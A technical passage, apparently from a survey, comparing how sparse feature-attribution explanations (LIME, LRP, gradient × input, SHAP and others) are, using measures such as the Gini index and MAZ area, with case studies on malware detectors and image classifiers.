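Both methods depend on which value of a feature is coded as zero. Suppose we recode x₂ by subtracting 0.5 from it and add 0.5 to the bias of h₁ to compensate. The input becomes (2, −0.5, 1, 1), but h₁ is still 1, y is still 3, and the gradient is the same. The recoding leaves h₁ and y unchanged for every other input too. But gradient × input and LRP-0 now give (6, −1.5, −3, 0), so the non-zero count rises from 2 to 3.

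The weights now add up to only 1.5, because half of the relevance of h₁ went to the bias. Some implementations return that share to the features. In the newsgroup study, Arras, Horn and colleagues divided each bias equally among the unit's inputs. Doing so here would add 0.375 to each of the four weights and raise the count to 4, because even x₄, which has no influence on h₁, would get a non-zero weight.

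Recoding can also make every weight zero. In the original example, subtracting 2 from x₁ and 1 from each of x₃ and x₄, with matching changes to the biases, changes the input to (0, 0, 0, 0), so the count of non-zero weights is 0.

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the problem on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network on images with a background of 0 and strokes of 1. For a second network, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel the shift. The two networks had identical outputs and gradients, but gradient × input and LRP produced different heatmaps for them. In the first coding, the background must have a weight of zero. In the second, pure white strokes have the value 0, so they get zero weight instead. Kindermans and colleagues also showed that they could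 make a pattern of their choice appear in the explanation by choosing the shift.

Background pixels can be important evidence, since a 4 differs from a 9 partly in having an open top. For some of their MNIST experiments, Bach and colleagues coded white pixels as −1 and black ones as 1 so that both could carry evidence. LRP then gave strong positive weights to the blank area at the top of a 4. When they inverted the blank pixels with the highest weights, the score for the correct digit fell quickly. If the background had been 0, LRP-0 would have given these pixels zero weight, and the explanation would have been sparser but left out this evidence.

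Researchers often standardise the pixels in photographs by subtracting an average and dividing by the standard deviation. A common average for the red channel is about 123.7 on a scale from 0 to 255. Pixel values in ordinary image files are whole numbers, so none becomes exactly zero after this step. Gradient × input then gives nearly every pixel a non-zero weight, including those in a plain black background.

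Standardising tabular data has a similar effect. In the loan example, an applicant with no missed payments has a raw value of zero for that feature, so it gets no weight. After standardisation, zero means an average number of missed payments, so a clean record can count in the applicant's favour. But income would get no weight for an applicant whose income is exactly average. Higgs and colleagues consider this reasonable for explaining why a forecast differs from the forecast for average conditions, but warn that the average state may never occur.

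With text, the number of non-zero weights depends on how the model represents words. If the input records which of 20,000 words are present, a post with 200 distinct words has at least 19,800 weights of zero. The newsgroup classifier used word embeddings of 300 numbers each. LRP gave each number a relevance, and Arras, Horn and colleagues added these up to get one weight per word. The numbers in an embedding are rarely zero, and their relevances rarely cancel. Nearly every word therefore gets a non-zero weight, apart from those that max-pooling excludes, so the count mostly reflects the length of the text. Counting the individual relevances instead of the word weights would make the count hundreds of times larger.

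### LIME on the same network

LIME can be run on the original four-input example by setting features to zero. Since x₂ is already zero, only x₁, x₃ and x₄ need to vary, which gives eight combinations with the following outputs.

| | x₄ kept | x₄ removed |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₃ kept | 3 | 3 |
| Only x₃ removed from the pair | 6 | 6 |
| Only x₁ removed from the pair | 5 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₃ removed | 5 | 0 |

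If all eight count equally, each feature's least-squares weight is the average output with the feature minus the average output without it. This is 4.75 − 2.25 = 2.5 for x₄, 2 for x₁ and −1.5 for x₃. With K = 1, K-LASSO keeps only x₄, the one non-zero feature that has zero weight under gradient × input and LRP-0.

The table shows that removing x₄ changes nothing while x₁ is present, because x₁ keeps h₂ inactive. Once x₁ is gone, x₄ activates h₂ and adds 5 to the output. LIME averages these effects of 0 and 5. Gradient × input and LRP-0 use only the units that are active for the original input, and x₄ does not reach any of them, so both give x₄ a zero. Neither result is a mistake, because x₄ contributed nothing to this output but would matter if x₁ were missing.

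Removing x₁ alone raises the output from 3 to 5, because h₂ becomes active. Yet gradient × input gives x₁ a weight of +6, which suggests that the output would fall without it. Ancona and colleagues compare gradient-based methods with Occlusion-1, which removes one feature at a time and records the change. Here it would give (−2, 0, −3, 0), which has the same number of non-zero weights as gradient × input but the opposite sign for x₁.

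LIME's attributions depend on how much weight the fit gives to variants close to the original. If each removed feature halves a variant's weight in the fit, the attributions of x₁, x₃ and x₄ become 0.67, −2 and 1.67, and with K = 1 LIME keeps x₃ instead of x₄. As the weight shifts further towards close variants, LIME's attributions approach those of Occlusion-1, and the attribution of x₄ approaches zero.

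These disagreements arise because the network is not linear. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient × input, LRP with the ε-rule and Occlusion-1 all give the same weights for a linear model. LIME would also give these weights if it removed features by setting them to zero and had no limit on K. In Ancona and colleagues' experiments, a shallow network that classified film reviews behaved almost linearly, and the gradient-based methods and Occlusion-1 gave equivalent results.

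## Counting when almost no weight is exactly zero

Gradient × input and LRP often give nearly every feature a non-zero weight for photographs and word embeddings. Their non-zero counts are then close to the number of features, however the weights are distributed. A pixel with a weight of 0.000001 counts as much as one with a large weight, although nobody would notice it on a heatmap.

Rounding errors can also change the count. Suppose a feature affects the output along three paths, which contribute 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3. Its weight should be exactly zero. A computer that adds these numbers from left to right in single precision, a common 32-bit format, gets zero. If it adds 0.2 and −0.3 first, it gets about −0.000000007, and the feature counts as non-zero. In double precision, the result is non-zero in either order. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and not always in the same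 order, so two runs of the same explanation can have different counts.

Researchers therefore also use measures that account for the size of the weights, and these can reverse the count's ranking. In an invented example, two explanations each cover ten features. Vector A has four weights of 0.25 and six of zero, while vector B has one weight of 0.91 and nine of 0.01.

| Measure | A | B | Sparser | Needs model runs |
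|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero count | 4 | 10 | A | No |
| Thresholded count (cut-off 0.02) | 4 | 1 | B | No |
| Area under the MAZ curve | 0.60 | 0.89 | B | No |
| Gini index | 0.60 | 0.81 | B | No |
| Entropy | 1.39 | 0.50 | B | No |
| Effective complexity (10% tolerance) | 4 | 1 | B | Yes |

A sparser explanation has lower values for the two counts, entropy, and effective complexity, and higher values for the Gini index and the MAZ area. All of these measures use the absolute values of any negative weights.

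### Thresholded count and mass around zero

The thresholded count is the number of weights whose size exceeds a cut-off τ:

number of i with |wᵢ| > τ.

At a cut-off of τ = 0.02, all four non-zero weights in A count, but only the largest weight in B does. The counts depend heavily on τ. At 0.005 they are 4 for A and 10 for B, the same as without a cut-off, and at 0.3 they are 0 and 1.

Weights from different methods have different units, so researchers usually rescale them before applying a cut-off. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) rescales them to lie between −1 and 1. In one malicious Android app it examines, LRP gave 14 features weights above 0.2, few enough for an analyst to check by hand, while LEMNA, a method that fits a mixture of linear models to perturbed inputs, gave 2,048.

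*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky et al., 2026), a framework for explaining models that read documents, instead divides each weight by the sum of all the weights and reports the share of features above 0.001. This score can be misleading for long inputs. If 2,000 features have equal weights, each holds 0.0005 of the total, so none exceeds the cut-off. The explanation then gets the best possible score, 0, even though its weights are spread as evenly as possible. Dividing by the largest weight would avoid this, because every rescaled weight would be 1.

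Mass around zero (MAZ) does not require a single cut-off. Warnecke and colleagues define it as the share of rescaled weights between −r and r, and plot it as r grows from 0 to 1. If the rescaling divides every weight by the largest one in size, this is

MAZ(r) = share of i with |wᵢ| / max|w| ≤ r.

At r = 0, MAZ is the share of weights that are exactly zero. A sparse explanation's MAZ curve rises steeply near zero and then flattens. The area under the curve summarises it in one number.

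In A, the rescaled weights are four ones and six zeros. The curve stays at 0.6 until r reaches 1, so the area is 0.60. In B, the nine small weights become 0.01/0.91 ≈ 0.011. The curve stays at 0 until r = 0.011, then rises to 0.9, so the area is 0.9 × (1 − 0.011) ≈ 0.89.

A weight with a rescaled size of s lies inside the window for all values of r from s to 1, so it adds 1 − s to the total before averaging. The area is therefore

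1 − (average size of the weights) / (largest size).

A weakness of the MAZ area, as this formula shows, is that it doesn't depend on how the remaining weight is divided among the features below the largest. Suppose one explanation of ten features has two non-zero weights, both 0.5, and another has six, one of 0.5 and five of 0.1. The average weight is 0.1 and the largest is 0.5 in both, so both have an area of 0.80. Their Gini indices differ, at 0.80 for the first and 0.60 for the second.

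### Gini index and entropy

Economists use the Gini index to measure inequality of income. For attribution vectors, it measures how unequal the weights are. Let a₁ to a_d be the sizes of the d weights, sorted from smallest to largest. Then

G = Σ (2i − d − 1) · aᵢ / (d · Σ aᵢ).

With ten features, the multipliers 2i − d − 1 run from −9 for the smallest weight to 9 for the largest. In A, the four non-zero weights have the multipliers 3, 5, 7 and 9, which add up to 24, so G = 24 × 0.25 / 10 = 0.60. In B, the multipliers of the nine small weights add up to −9 and the largest weight's multiplier is 9, so G = (9 × 0.91 − 9 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.81.

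Entropy measures how evenly the total attribution is spread. If pᵢ is the share of the total that feature i holds, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where features with zero weight add nothing. It is 0 when one feature holds everything and ln d when all have equal weights. For A it is −4 × 0.25 × ln 0.25 = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. For B, the largest weight adds −0.91 × ln 0.91 ≈ 0.09 and the nine others add −9 × 0.01 × ln 0.01 ≈ 0.41, which gives 0.50. These values are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Raising e to the power of the entropy converts it into an equivalent number of equally weighted features, which is 4 for A and about 1.6 for B.

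Most of B's entropy comes from its nine small weights, although they hold only 9% of the attribution. In *Explanation Space*, Rezaei and Liu (2024) object to entropy partly because many tiny weights can add up to a large entropy. If B's 9% were spread over 9,000 features instead of nine, its entropy would rise from 0.50 to 1.12. In their example, they explained a classifier of household devices' electricity use both by points in time and by frequencies. Entropy was slightly lower for the frequencies (3.35 against 3.50), but the explanation by points in time looked much sparser on a plot. The time explanation had twice as many features, many with small non-zero weights.

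Neither the Gini index nor entropy can handle a vector of ten zeros, because both formulas would divide by zero.

### Effective complexity

All the measures so far use only the attribution vector. *On Quantitative Aspects of Model Interpretability* (Nguyen and Martínez, 2020) proposes effective complexity, which also uses the model. It is the smallest number of top-ranked features that must keep their values for the output to stay within a chosen tolerance.

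To calculate it, one removes features in order, starting with the smallest weight, and runs the model after each removal. Suppose A and B explain two linear models with an output of 1, and removing a feature lowers the output by exactly its weight. With a tolerance of 10%, one can remove only the six zeros from A, which leaves four features. In B, removing all nine small weights lowers the output by only 9%, so one feature is enough. With a tolerance of 5%, one can remove only five of B's small weights, which leaves five features and makes A the sparser explanation again.

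Saifullah and colleagues stop removing features when the squared relative change in the output exceeds 0.1. This lets the output change by up to about 32%, so a predicted probability of 0.90 could fall to about 0.62. They remove features in groups of 1% to save time, but their metrics that remove features in ranked order still took about three seconds per explanation in document classification.

Effective complexity is computed by running the model, so it also depends on whether the explanation is right. Suppose the model behind B ignored the feature with a weight of 0.91 and relied entirely on one of the other nine. The Gini index would still be 0.81, but the procedure would remove the decisive feature early, and effective complexity could be as high as 10. A high effective complexity can mean either that the model uses many features or that the explanation ranks them badly.

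### Six criteria for a sparsity measure

Hurley and Rickard (2009), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, set out six criteria that a measure of sparsity should meet. The criteria come from signal processing and economics, and several have names that refer to wealth. The table applies them to the non-zero count, the same count as a share of all features, and the Gini index.

| Criterion | Count | Share | Gini index |
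|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood: moving some weight from a larger to a smaller one lowers sparsity | No | No | Yes |
| Scaling: multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rising tide: adding the same amount to every weight lowers sparsity | No | No | Yes |
| Cloning: appending a copy of the whole list changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bill Gates: once one weight is large enough, making it larger raises sparsity | No | No | Yes |
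| Babies: adding features with zero weight raises sparsity | No | Yes | Yes |

The count fails the Robin Hood and rising tide criteria because it changes only when a weight becomes zero or stops being zero. For example, if we move 0.4 from B's largest weight to one of the small ones, the two become 0.51 and 0.41. The count is still 10, but the Gini index falls from 0.81 to 0.73. Hurley and Rickard proved that the Gini index meets all six criteria. The only other measure in their comparison that did was the pq-mean, a ratio of two kinds of average, and it did so only for some settings.

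The babies criterion, under which adding zero weights must increase sparsity, is debatable for explanations. A list of ten words takes the same time to read however long the text is, so the count, which stays at 10, seems the better measure of reading effort. The Gini index measures how selective the explanation is, given how many features it could have included.

### Inputs of different lengths

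If k features have equal weights and the rest have none, the Gini index is 1 − k/d. Its maximum, with a single non-zero weight, is therefore 1 − 1/d. This is 0.90 for ten features and 0.995 for 200, so B's 0.81 is close to the highest value possible for its length. Many language models also pad short texts with empty tokens. If these get zero weight, including them raises the Gini index and makes the explanation look sparser.

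This does not matter when two methods explain the same input using the same features, but it can distort averages over texts of different lengths.

Dividing the Gini index by 1 − 1/d raises its maximum to 1, but then it no longer meets the cloning criterion. A's score would be 0.67, and it would fall to 0.63 if one appended a copy of the list. Rezaei and Liu also wanted a measure that gives exactly 1 for a single non-zero weight. They rescale the weights so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1, and define sparsity as

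S = (Σ (1 − eᵢ) / (d − 1))^β,

where eᵢ is a rescaled weight and β is a constant greater than 1. Without β, most explanations in their data scored between 0.90 and 1, which made them hard to tell apart.

With β = 2, A scores (6/9)² ≈ 0.44 and B scores 1. The rescaling subtracts the smallest weight from every weight, which turns B's nine small weights into zeros. B therefore gets the same score as an explanation with a single non-zero weight, so this measure fails the rising tide criterion.

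The number of features can change the order in which a measure ranks two explanations. Suppose the input has 100 features instead of ten. A still has four weights of 0.25 and zeros elsewhere, and B still has one weight of 0.91, with the remaining 0.09 spread evenly over the other 99 features. The Gini index is now 0.96 for A and 0.90 for B, so it ranks A as sparser. Entropy (1.39 for A, 0.72 for B) and the MAZ area (0.96 for A, 0.99 for B) still rank B as sparser. A long tail of tiny weights therefore counts heavily against an explanation on the Gini index but hardly at all on the MAZ area. This matters for comparing LIME with LRP, because the studies that ranked them in opposite orders also used different measures. LRP was sparser by MAZ area on malware and vulnerability detectors, and LIME was sparser by Gini index on image classifiers.

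### The measures in current toolkits

Quantus (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2023), a Python toolkit for evaluating explanations, has three complexity metrics. "Sparseness" is the Gini index, "complexity" is entropy, and "effective complexity" is the number of weights above a cut-off, which needs no model runs. DocXEval calls this thresholded count "Sundararajan complexity" and uses "effective complexity" for a metric that does require model runs. Two studies that both report effective complexity may therefore have measured different things.

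Saifullah and colleagues used DocXEval to compare 13 explanation methods, including LIME and gradient × input but not LRP. The models classified documents, labelled the entries on forms and receipts, and answered questions about scanned pages. The researchers added up each method's weights within the same words and image patches before calculating any complexity metric, because otherwise methods that perturb whole groups of features would have looked simpler than methods that weight every pixel.

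Unlike gradient × input, LIME was among the four methods with the best average ranks for complexity. The LIME settings probably contributed to this, since Saifullah and colleagues used a Lasso penalty of 0.01, the same as Captum's default. On the Gini index, most differences between the methods were not statistically significant.

Saifullah and colleagues also checked whether the metrics agreed. Rankings by entropy, the Gini index and the thresholded count correlated at about 0.54 to 0.66, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Effective complexity correlated only very weakly with entropy and the Gini index, and not at all with the thresholded count. They expected this, since effective complexity is the only one of the four that depends on how the model responds to changed inputs. Because the other three agree only moderately, a method's rank can still depend on which of them a study reports.

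None of these metrics separates the sparsity a method finds from the sparsity its settings impose. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) explains image classifiers by sets of pixels that jointly affect the output, and reports sparser and more faithful heatmaps than earlier methods of this kind. The method looks for five sets per image and limits the number of pixels in each, so some of the sparsity comes from these limits, as it does with LIME's K.

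### Counting learned features

Researchers who study the inside of language models face the same problem with a different kind of feature. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a model's internal activations as a much longer list of learned features. Only a few features should be active for any input, and ideally each stands for a single concept. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) requires few active features to keep explanations readable, which is also why LIME limits its non-zero weights.

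Zhang and Wang count a feature as active if its activation exceeds a cut-off, typically 0.00001, and average the count over inputs. This measures how many learned features are present, not how much each contributed to the output. The researchers warn that the count can mislead when training does not penalise negligible activations, since many features may have tiny values above the cut-off. They therefore also report "effective sparsity", the number of features, taken from the largest down, needed to reach 75% or 95% of the total activation.

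Effective sparsity has a clear meaning, but the choice of percentage can change which vector counts as sparser. For the attribution vectors above, the 75% version gives 3 for A and 1 for B. The 95% version gives 4 for A and 5 for B, because B's largest weight covers 91% of the total and reaching 95% takes four of its small weights.

A low count also does not guarantee that the active features are easy to interpret. Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 sparse autoencoders and ranked each one's features by their average share of the total activation. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature, then used it to put three new examples in order of activation. It got the order right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features with the largest shares, and 64.1% for the rest. The features that dominate an explanation were therefore slightly harder to describe than those a cut-off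 would remove. Autoencoders with fewer active features also tended to concentrate more of the activation in a few of them. Zhang and Wang leave open whether stronger pressure for sparsity separates concepts more finely or mainly suppresses the minor features.

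## Malware and vulnerability detectors: LIME is less sparse than LRP

When a detector flags an Android app as malware, a security analyst may have to find the code responsible. Warnecke and colleagues argue that this makes sparsity more important in security than in computer vision. People can take in a heatmap at a glance, but they have to read a program's instructions one by one, and the longest app in the study has about 520,000 of them. The researchers compared six explanation methods on four neural networks for security tasks, and LRP's explanations were sparser than LIME's on all four. The network designs date from 2017 and 2018 and have only four to six layers, so the results may not apply to today's much larger models.

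### Four detectors and six methods

| Detector | What it detects | Input | Type of network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Malicious Android apps | Presence or absence of permissions, system calls, web addresses and so on | Fully connected | 98.0% |
| Mimicus+ | Malicious PDF files | Presence or absence of 135 document properties | Fully connected | 99.4% |
| DAMD | Malicious Android apps | The app's full sequence of bytecode instructions | Convolutional | 94.9% |
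| VulDeePecker | Vulnerable C and C++ code | Snippets of 50 tokens | Recurrent (LSTM) | 90.8% |

LIME, LEMNA and SHAP are the three methods that only need to query the network. LEMNA was designed for security applications. SHAP fits a regression to perturbed inputs, as LIME does, but weights the inputs so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a payoff fairly among players.

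The other three methods, LRP, plain gradients and integrated gradients, use the network's internals. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input, such as all zeros, to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. Plain gradients uses ∂y/∂xᵢ as the weight of feature i. The study did not test gradient × input, which multiplies this derivative by the feature's value.

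Warnecke and colleagues ran LRP using the ε-rule with ε = 0.001. They ran LIME using 500 variants of each input and an L1 penalty, as in the Lasso. They state no K, so nothing directly capped the number of non-zero weights.

### Which explanations were sparsest

The study measures sparsity by the area under the MAZ curve, which is higher when more of the weights are close to zero.

| MAZ area (higher is sparser) | LIME | LRP | Gradients | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LEMNA |
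|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 0.757 | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.783 | 0.681 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.752 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.858 | 0.716 | 0.727 |
| DAMD | 0.833 | 0.964 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.713 | 0.625 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.745 | 0.827 | 0.816 | 0.839 | 0.813 | 0.416 |

The area equals 1 minus the ratio of the average weight to the largest, so LIME's average weight on Drebin+ was about 24% of its largest, compared with 15% for LRP. The gap was widest on DAMD, at about 17% for LIME and 4% for LRP.

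For the malicious app described earlier, which is one of DAMD's inputs, LRP gave 14 weights above 0.2 and LEMNA gave 2,048. The app belongs to GoldDream, a family of malware that spies on phone users. LRP highlighted instructions in a method that intercepts incoming text messages and calls and saves them to files, which GoldDream later sends to an external server. An analyst who checked those few instructions would have found the malicious behaviour.

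LEMNA's explanations are dense partly because its regression limits the total difference between the weights of neighbouring features, on the assumption that neighbouring instructions often matter together. For DAMD and VulDeePecker, Warnecke and colleagues set this limit to 0.001, which pushes neighbours towards nearly equal weights. On VulDeePecker, LEMNA's average weight was more than half its largest.

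LIME's result also depends on its settings. With K set to 10, the LIME package's default for text and tables, an app with 10,000 instructions would have at least 9,990 weights of zero and a MAZ area of at least 0.999. LRP averaged 0.964 on DAMD, and LIME with this setting would exceed that on any app with more than about 280 instructions. So LRP was sparser on DAMD because LIME could give non-zero weights to many features.

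Some of that spread was probably noise, because LIME estimated all the weights from only 500 variants. When the researchers ran LIME repeatedly on the same DAMD apps, the top 50 instructions from different runs shared only 4% on average, or two instructions. On the other detectors, the top ten features overlapped by 45% to 48%. LRP uses no random sampling, so its lists were always identical.

### Descriptive accuracy

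To check whether the highlighted features matter to the network, Warnecke and colleagues also measured descriptive accuracy. They removed the k features with the highest weights and recorded the score that the network still gave to its original prediction:

DAₖ = f_c(x without its k highest-weighted features),

where c is the class that the network originally predicted. If the explanation has found the features on which the network relies, this score falls quickly as k grows. The area under the curve summarises the test, and lower values are better. For Drebin+ and Mimicus+, removing a feature meant setting it to zero. For DAMD, the researchers replaced instructions with one that does nothing, and for VulDeePecker they replaced tokens with vectors of zeros.

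| Descriptive accuracy (lower is better) | LIME | LRP | Gradients | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 0.580 | 0.474 | 0.472 | 0.446 | 0.891 | 0.656 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.257 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.206 | 0.565 | 0.405 |
| DAMD | 0.919 | 0.504 | 0.858 | 0.499 | 0.966 | 0.983 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.571 | 0.625 | 0.856 | 0.574 | 0.869 | 0.764 |

LRP was sparser and more accurate than LIME on three of the detectors. But sparse explanations were not always accurate. On DAMD, gradients were nearly as sparse as LRP (0.949 against 0.964) but much less accurate (0.858 against 0.504, where lower is better). Removing the instructions that gradients ranked highest had little effect on the network's prediction, so an analyst would have learned little about the prediction from reading them.

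On VulDeePecker, LIME was less sparse than LRP (0.745 against 0.827) but more accurate (0.571 against 0.625, where lower is better). This detector suits LIME because 500 variants are plenty for 50 tokens. LIME also learns from variants with missing tokens, which is close to what the test measures. LIME did slightly worse than LRP on the 135 features of Mimicus+ and far worse on the long inputs of DAMD.

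Warnecke and colleagues require an effective explanation method to be both accurate and sparse, since a method can be either without the other. They do not say how much accuracy a gain in sparsity is worth, so the requirement does not settle whether LIME or LRP is better for VulDeePecker. Integrated gradients nearly makes the choice unnecessary, since it was the sparsest method on VulDeePecker and almost exactly as accurate as LIME. The researchers recommend integrated gradients and LRP for security systems in general, and LIME when an analyst can only query the model.

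### Why gradients and LRP nearly coincide

On Drebin+ and Mimicus+, plain gradients and LRP had the same MAZ areas to three decimal places and almost the same descriptive accuracy. Warnecke (2024), in *Security Viewpoints on Explainable Machine Learning*, cites Ancona and colleagues for the result that the two methods are identical in networks with linear layers and ReLUs. Strictly, that result applies to gradient × input, not plain gradients. LRP gives no weight to a feature whose value is zero, but the gradient for that feature can be large.

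This is probably because the inputs to these two detectors are binary. If an app requests a permission, for example, that feature has a value of 1, and multiplying the gradient by 1 changes nothing. If the hidden units are ReLUs, plain gradients, gradient × input and LRP therefore give the same weights to features that are present, apart from small effects of ε, and differ only on absent features.

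The researchers seem to have left absent features out of the scores. Drebin+ has hundreds of thousands of possible features, and any one app has few of them. LRP gives absent features zero weight, so including them would have put its MAZ area close to 1 instead of 0.846.

If this is right, gradient × input would also have been sparser than LIME on Drebin+ and Mimicus+. The same inference does not work for DAMD and VulDeePecker, which represent each instruction or token as a vector of numbers other than 0 and 1. Multiplying by those numbers changes the weights, so the poor accuracy of plain gradients there does not show that gradient × input would also do badly.

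### Explanations with no non-zero weights

For one benign Android app, SHAP gave every feature a weight of zero. This is the lowest possible count of non-zero weights, but the analyst learns nothing about why the detector classified the app as harmless.

The cause is how SHAP and LIME perturb the input. A few suspicious features are enough to make an app look malicious, so removing features at random often makes a malicious app look benign. Removing features from a benign app rarely makes it look malicious, so the detector labels nearly all of its variants benign and the regression has almost no differences to explain.

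In the experiments, an explanation was sometimes usable when only 5% of the variants switched class. For Drebin+, 24.2% of benign apps and 97.1% of malicious apps reached that level. For DAMD, the figures were 5.9% and 94.8%. Across the four detectors, about a third of the inputs on average did not reach it.

The zeros may accurately reflect that removing features from this app made no difference to its label, but they don't show the analyst what made the app look benign. For the same app, gradients highlighted the touchscreen, the launcher category and internet permission. Those features are also common in malicious apps, so Warnecke and colleagues concluded that the network had picked up an accidental pattern in its training data. An analyst could not have found this flaw from a list of zeros.

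An all-zero explanation also increases a method's average sparsity if the average includes it. LIME was less sparse than LRP despite this possible advantage. The researchers consider methods that use the network's internals free of the problem. LRP does avoid this particular cause, but it can still return only zeros, as it did when recoding set every input of the small example network to zero.

### Later comparisons in security

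Later studies support parts of these results but do not repeat the comparison of LIME with LRP. In *SoK*, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2023) tested explanations of detectors for malware, unusual system logs and manipulated images. Methods that work backwards through the network, such as integrated gradients, identified relevant features better than LIME and SHAP did, which agrees with most of the results for descriptive accuracy. The researchers also criticise the earlier study for lacking qualitative analysis. Their interviews with security experts suggested that explanations needed to be clearer and fit better with what experts know.

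*A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* applied LRP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT to three network traffic data sets. LRP and integrated gradients were slightly sparser than DeepLIFT on two of them. But the study added up each feature's scores over many inputs before measuring sparsity, so its results don't measure how much an analyst has to read for one alert. If ten alerts each depended on a different feature, every explanation would be short, but the total would have ten important features. On one of the two data sets where LRP was sparser, removing the features it ranked highest left the detector's accuracy unchanged or improved it.

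*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent comparison, though it does not include LRP. It introduces XSEC, a network that explains its own predictions, and compares it with nine other methods on five security data sets. LIME was the least sparse of the ten methods on four of the data sets, with the lowest MAZ area. On the fifth, which covers network attacks, LIME was sparser than plain gradients (0.809 against 0.726) but less sparse than integrated gradients (0.891).

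One of the data sets, like Mimicus+, has 135 features of PDF files, so the results of the two studies can be compared.

| MAZ area for PDF malware | Warnecke and colleagues | Shreekumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| LEMNA | 0.727 | 0.970 |
| SHAP | 0.716 | 0.942 |
| Gradients | 0.856 | 0.859 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.858 | 0.904 |

LIME was less sparse than both gradient-based methods in both studies. LEMNA and SHAP were the least sparse methods in the first study and the sparsest in the second. Shreekumar and colleagues standardised the features instead of making them binary and trained a different network, so a method's sparsity on one version of a task may not carry over to another. They also found that LEMNA and SHAP were generally less faithful than XSEC, even where those two methods were sparser.

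The newer study does not seem to have used a small K for LIME either. LIME's MAZ area of 0.785 requires an average of at least 29 non-zero weights out of 135. With ten non-zero weights (K = 10), the area would have been at least 0.926, and LIME would have been sparser than both gradient-based methods.

XSEC also shows how training for sparsity can produce empty explanations. It learns masks that select features, and its training penalises masks that select many features and different masks that select the same ones. When Shreekumar and colleagues removed the second penalty, the masks for the phishing data selected no features, and every explanation consisted of zeros.

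In another experiment, they trained XSEC on 100, 200 and 500 features of Windows malware and obtained similar MAZ curves. They point out that the measure treats 10 important features out of 100 the same as 50 out of 500, although 10 are much easier to read. The same problem affects the DAMD results. If LRP's explanation of an app with 520,000 instructions had the average MAZ area of 0.964, at least 18,000 of its weights would be non-zero.

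## Image classifiers: LIME is sparser than gradient × input and LRP

LIME was sparser than LRP in a benchmark of image classifiers from August 2026, the opposite of the result on malware and vulnerability detectors. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 explanation methods to eight classifiers, using the same 1,000 photographs for each. It measured sparsity with the Gini index, the "sparseness" metric in Quantus.

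| Sparseness (higher is sparser) | LIME | Gradient × input | AttnLRP | Grad-CAM | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.760 | 0.626 | – | 0.597 | 0.034 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.870 | 0.677 | 0.692 | 0.706 | 0.023 |
| Swin-B | 0.864 | 0.711 | – | 0.461 | 0.022 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.818 | 0.661 | – | 0.338 | 0.023 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.895 | 0.680 | – | 0.633 | 0.024 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.781 | 0.643 | – | 0.496 | 0.036 |
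| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.775 | 0.619 | – | 0.745 | 0.033 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.811 | 0.624 | – | 0.752 | 0.030 |

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and the other seven are vision transformers or hybrids of the two. AttnLRP is a version of LRP for transformers. Grad-CAM weights the network's last feature maps, often a grid of 7 × 7 cells, and enlarges the result to the image's size. RISE hides random parts of the image and averages the masks, weighting each by the classifier's score.

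LIME was sparser than gradient × input on all eight models, and it was the sparsest method on seven of them. On ViT-B/16, LIME scored 0.87, the same as a map with equal weights on 13% of the pixels and zeros elsewhere. Gradient × input's score on that model was the same as that of a map with equal weights on 32% of the pixels and zeros elsewhere.

### LRP on a transformer

The comparison with LRP covers only ViT-B/16. Captum's standard LRP did not run on any of the eight networks because each contains unsupported components. AttnLRP has rules for ordinary attention but not for the modified attention in the other six transformers, and ResNet-50 has no attention.

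A vision transformer treats patches of the image as tokens. To get its attention weights, the network calculates a score for every token and applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. AttnLRP passes the attention weights' half of the relevance back through the softmax using a linear approximation. If token j has the score zⱼ, the attention weight aⱼ and the relevance Rⱼ, the relevance of its score works out as

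R(zⱼ) = zⱼ · (Rⱼ − aⱼ · Σₖ Rₖ).

Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, so their attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and all the relevance (1) is on the first. The scores then receive 2 × (1 − 0.73) = 0.54 and 1 × (0 − 0.27) = −0.27. The second token had no relevance before this step, but it now has some because the first token's attention weight depends on both scores. The softmax rule therefore tends to replace exact zeros with small weights, so counting non-zero weights would be of little use for describing AttnLRP's maps.

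### What the statistical test can separate

Nishankar and colleagues used a Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each model and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than expected by chance. The differences in sparseness were significant (p ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁹ after correction for testing five metrics), but the test does not identify which methods differ.

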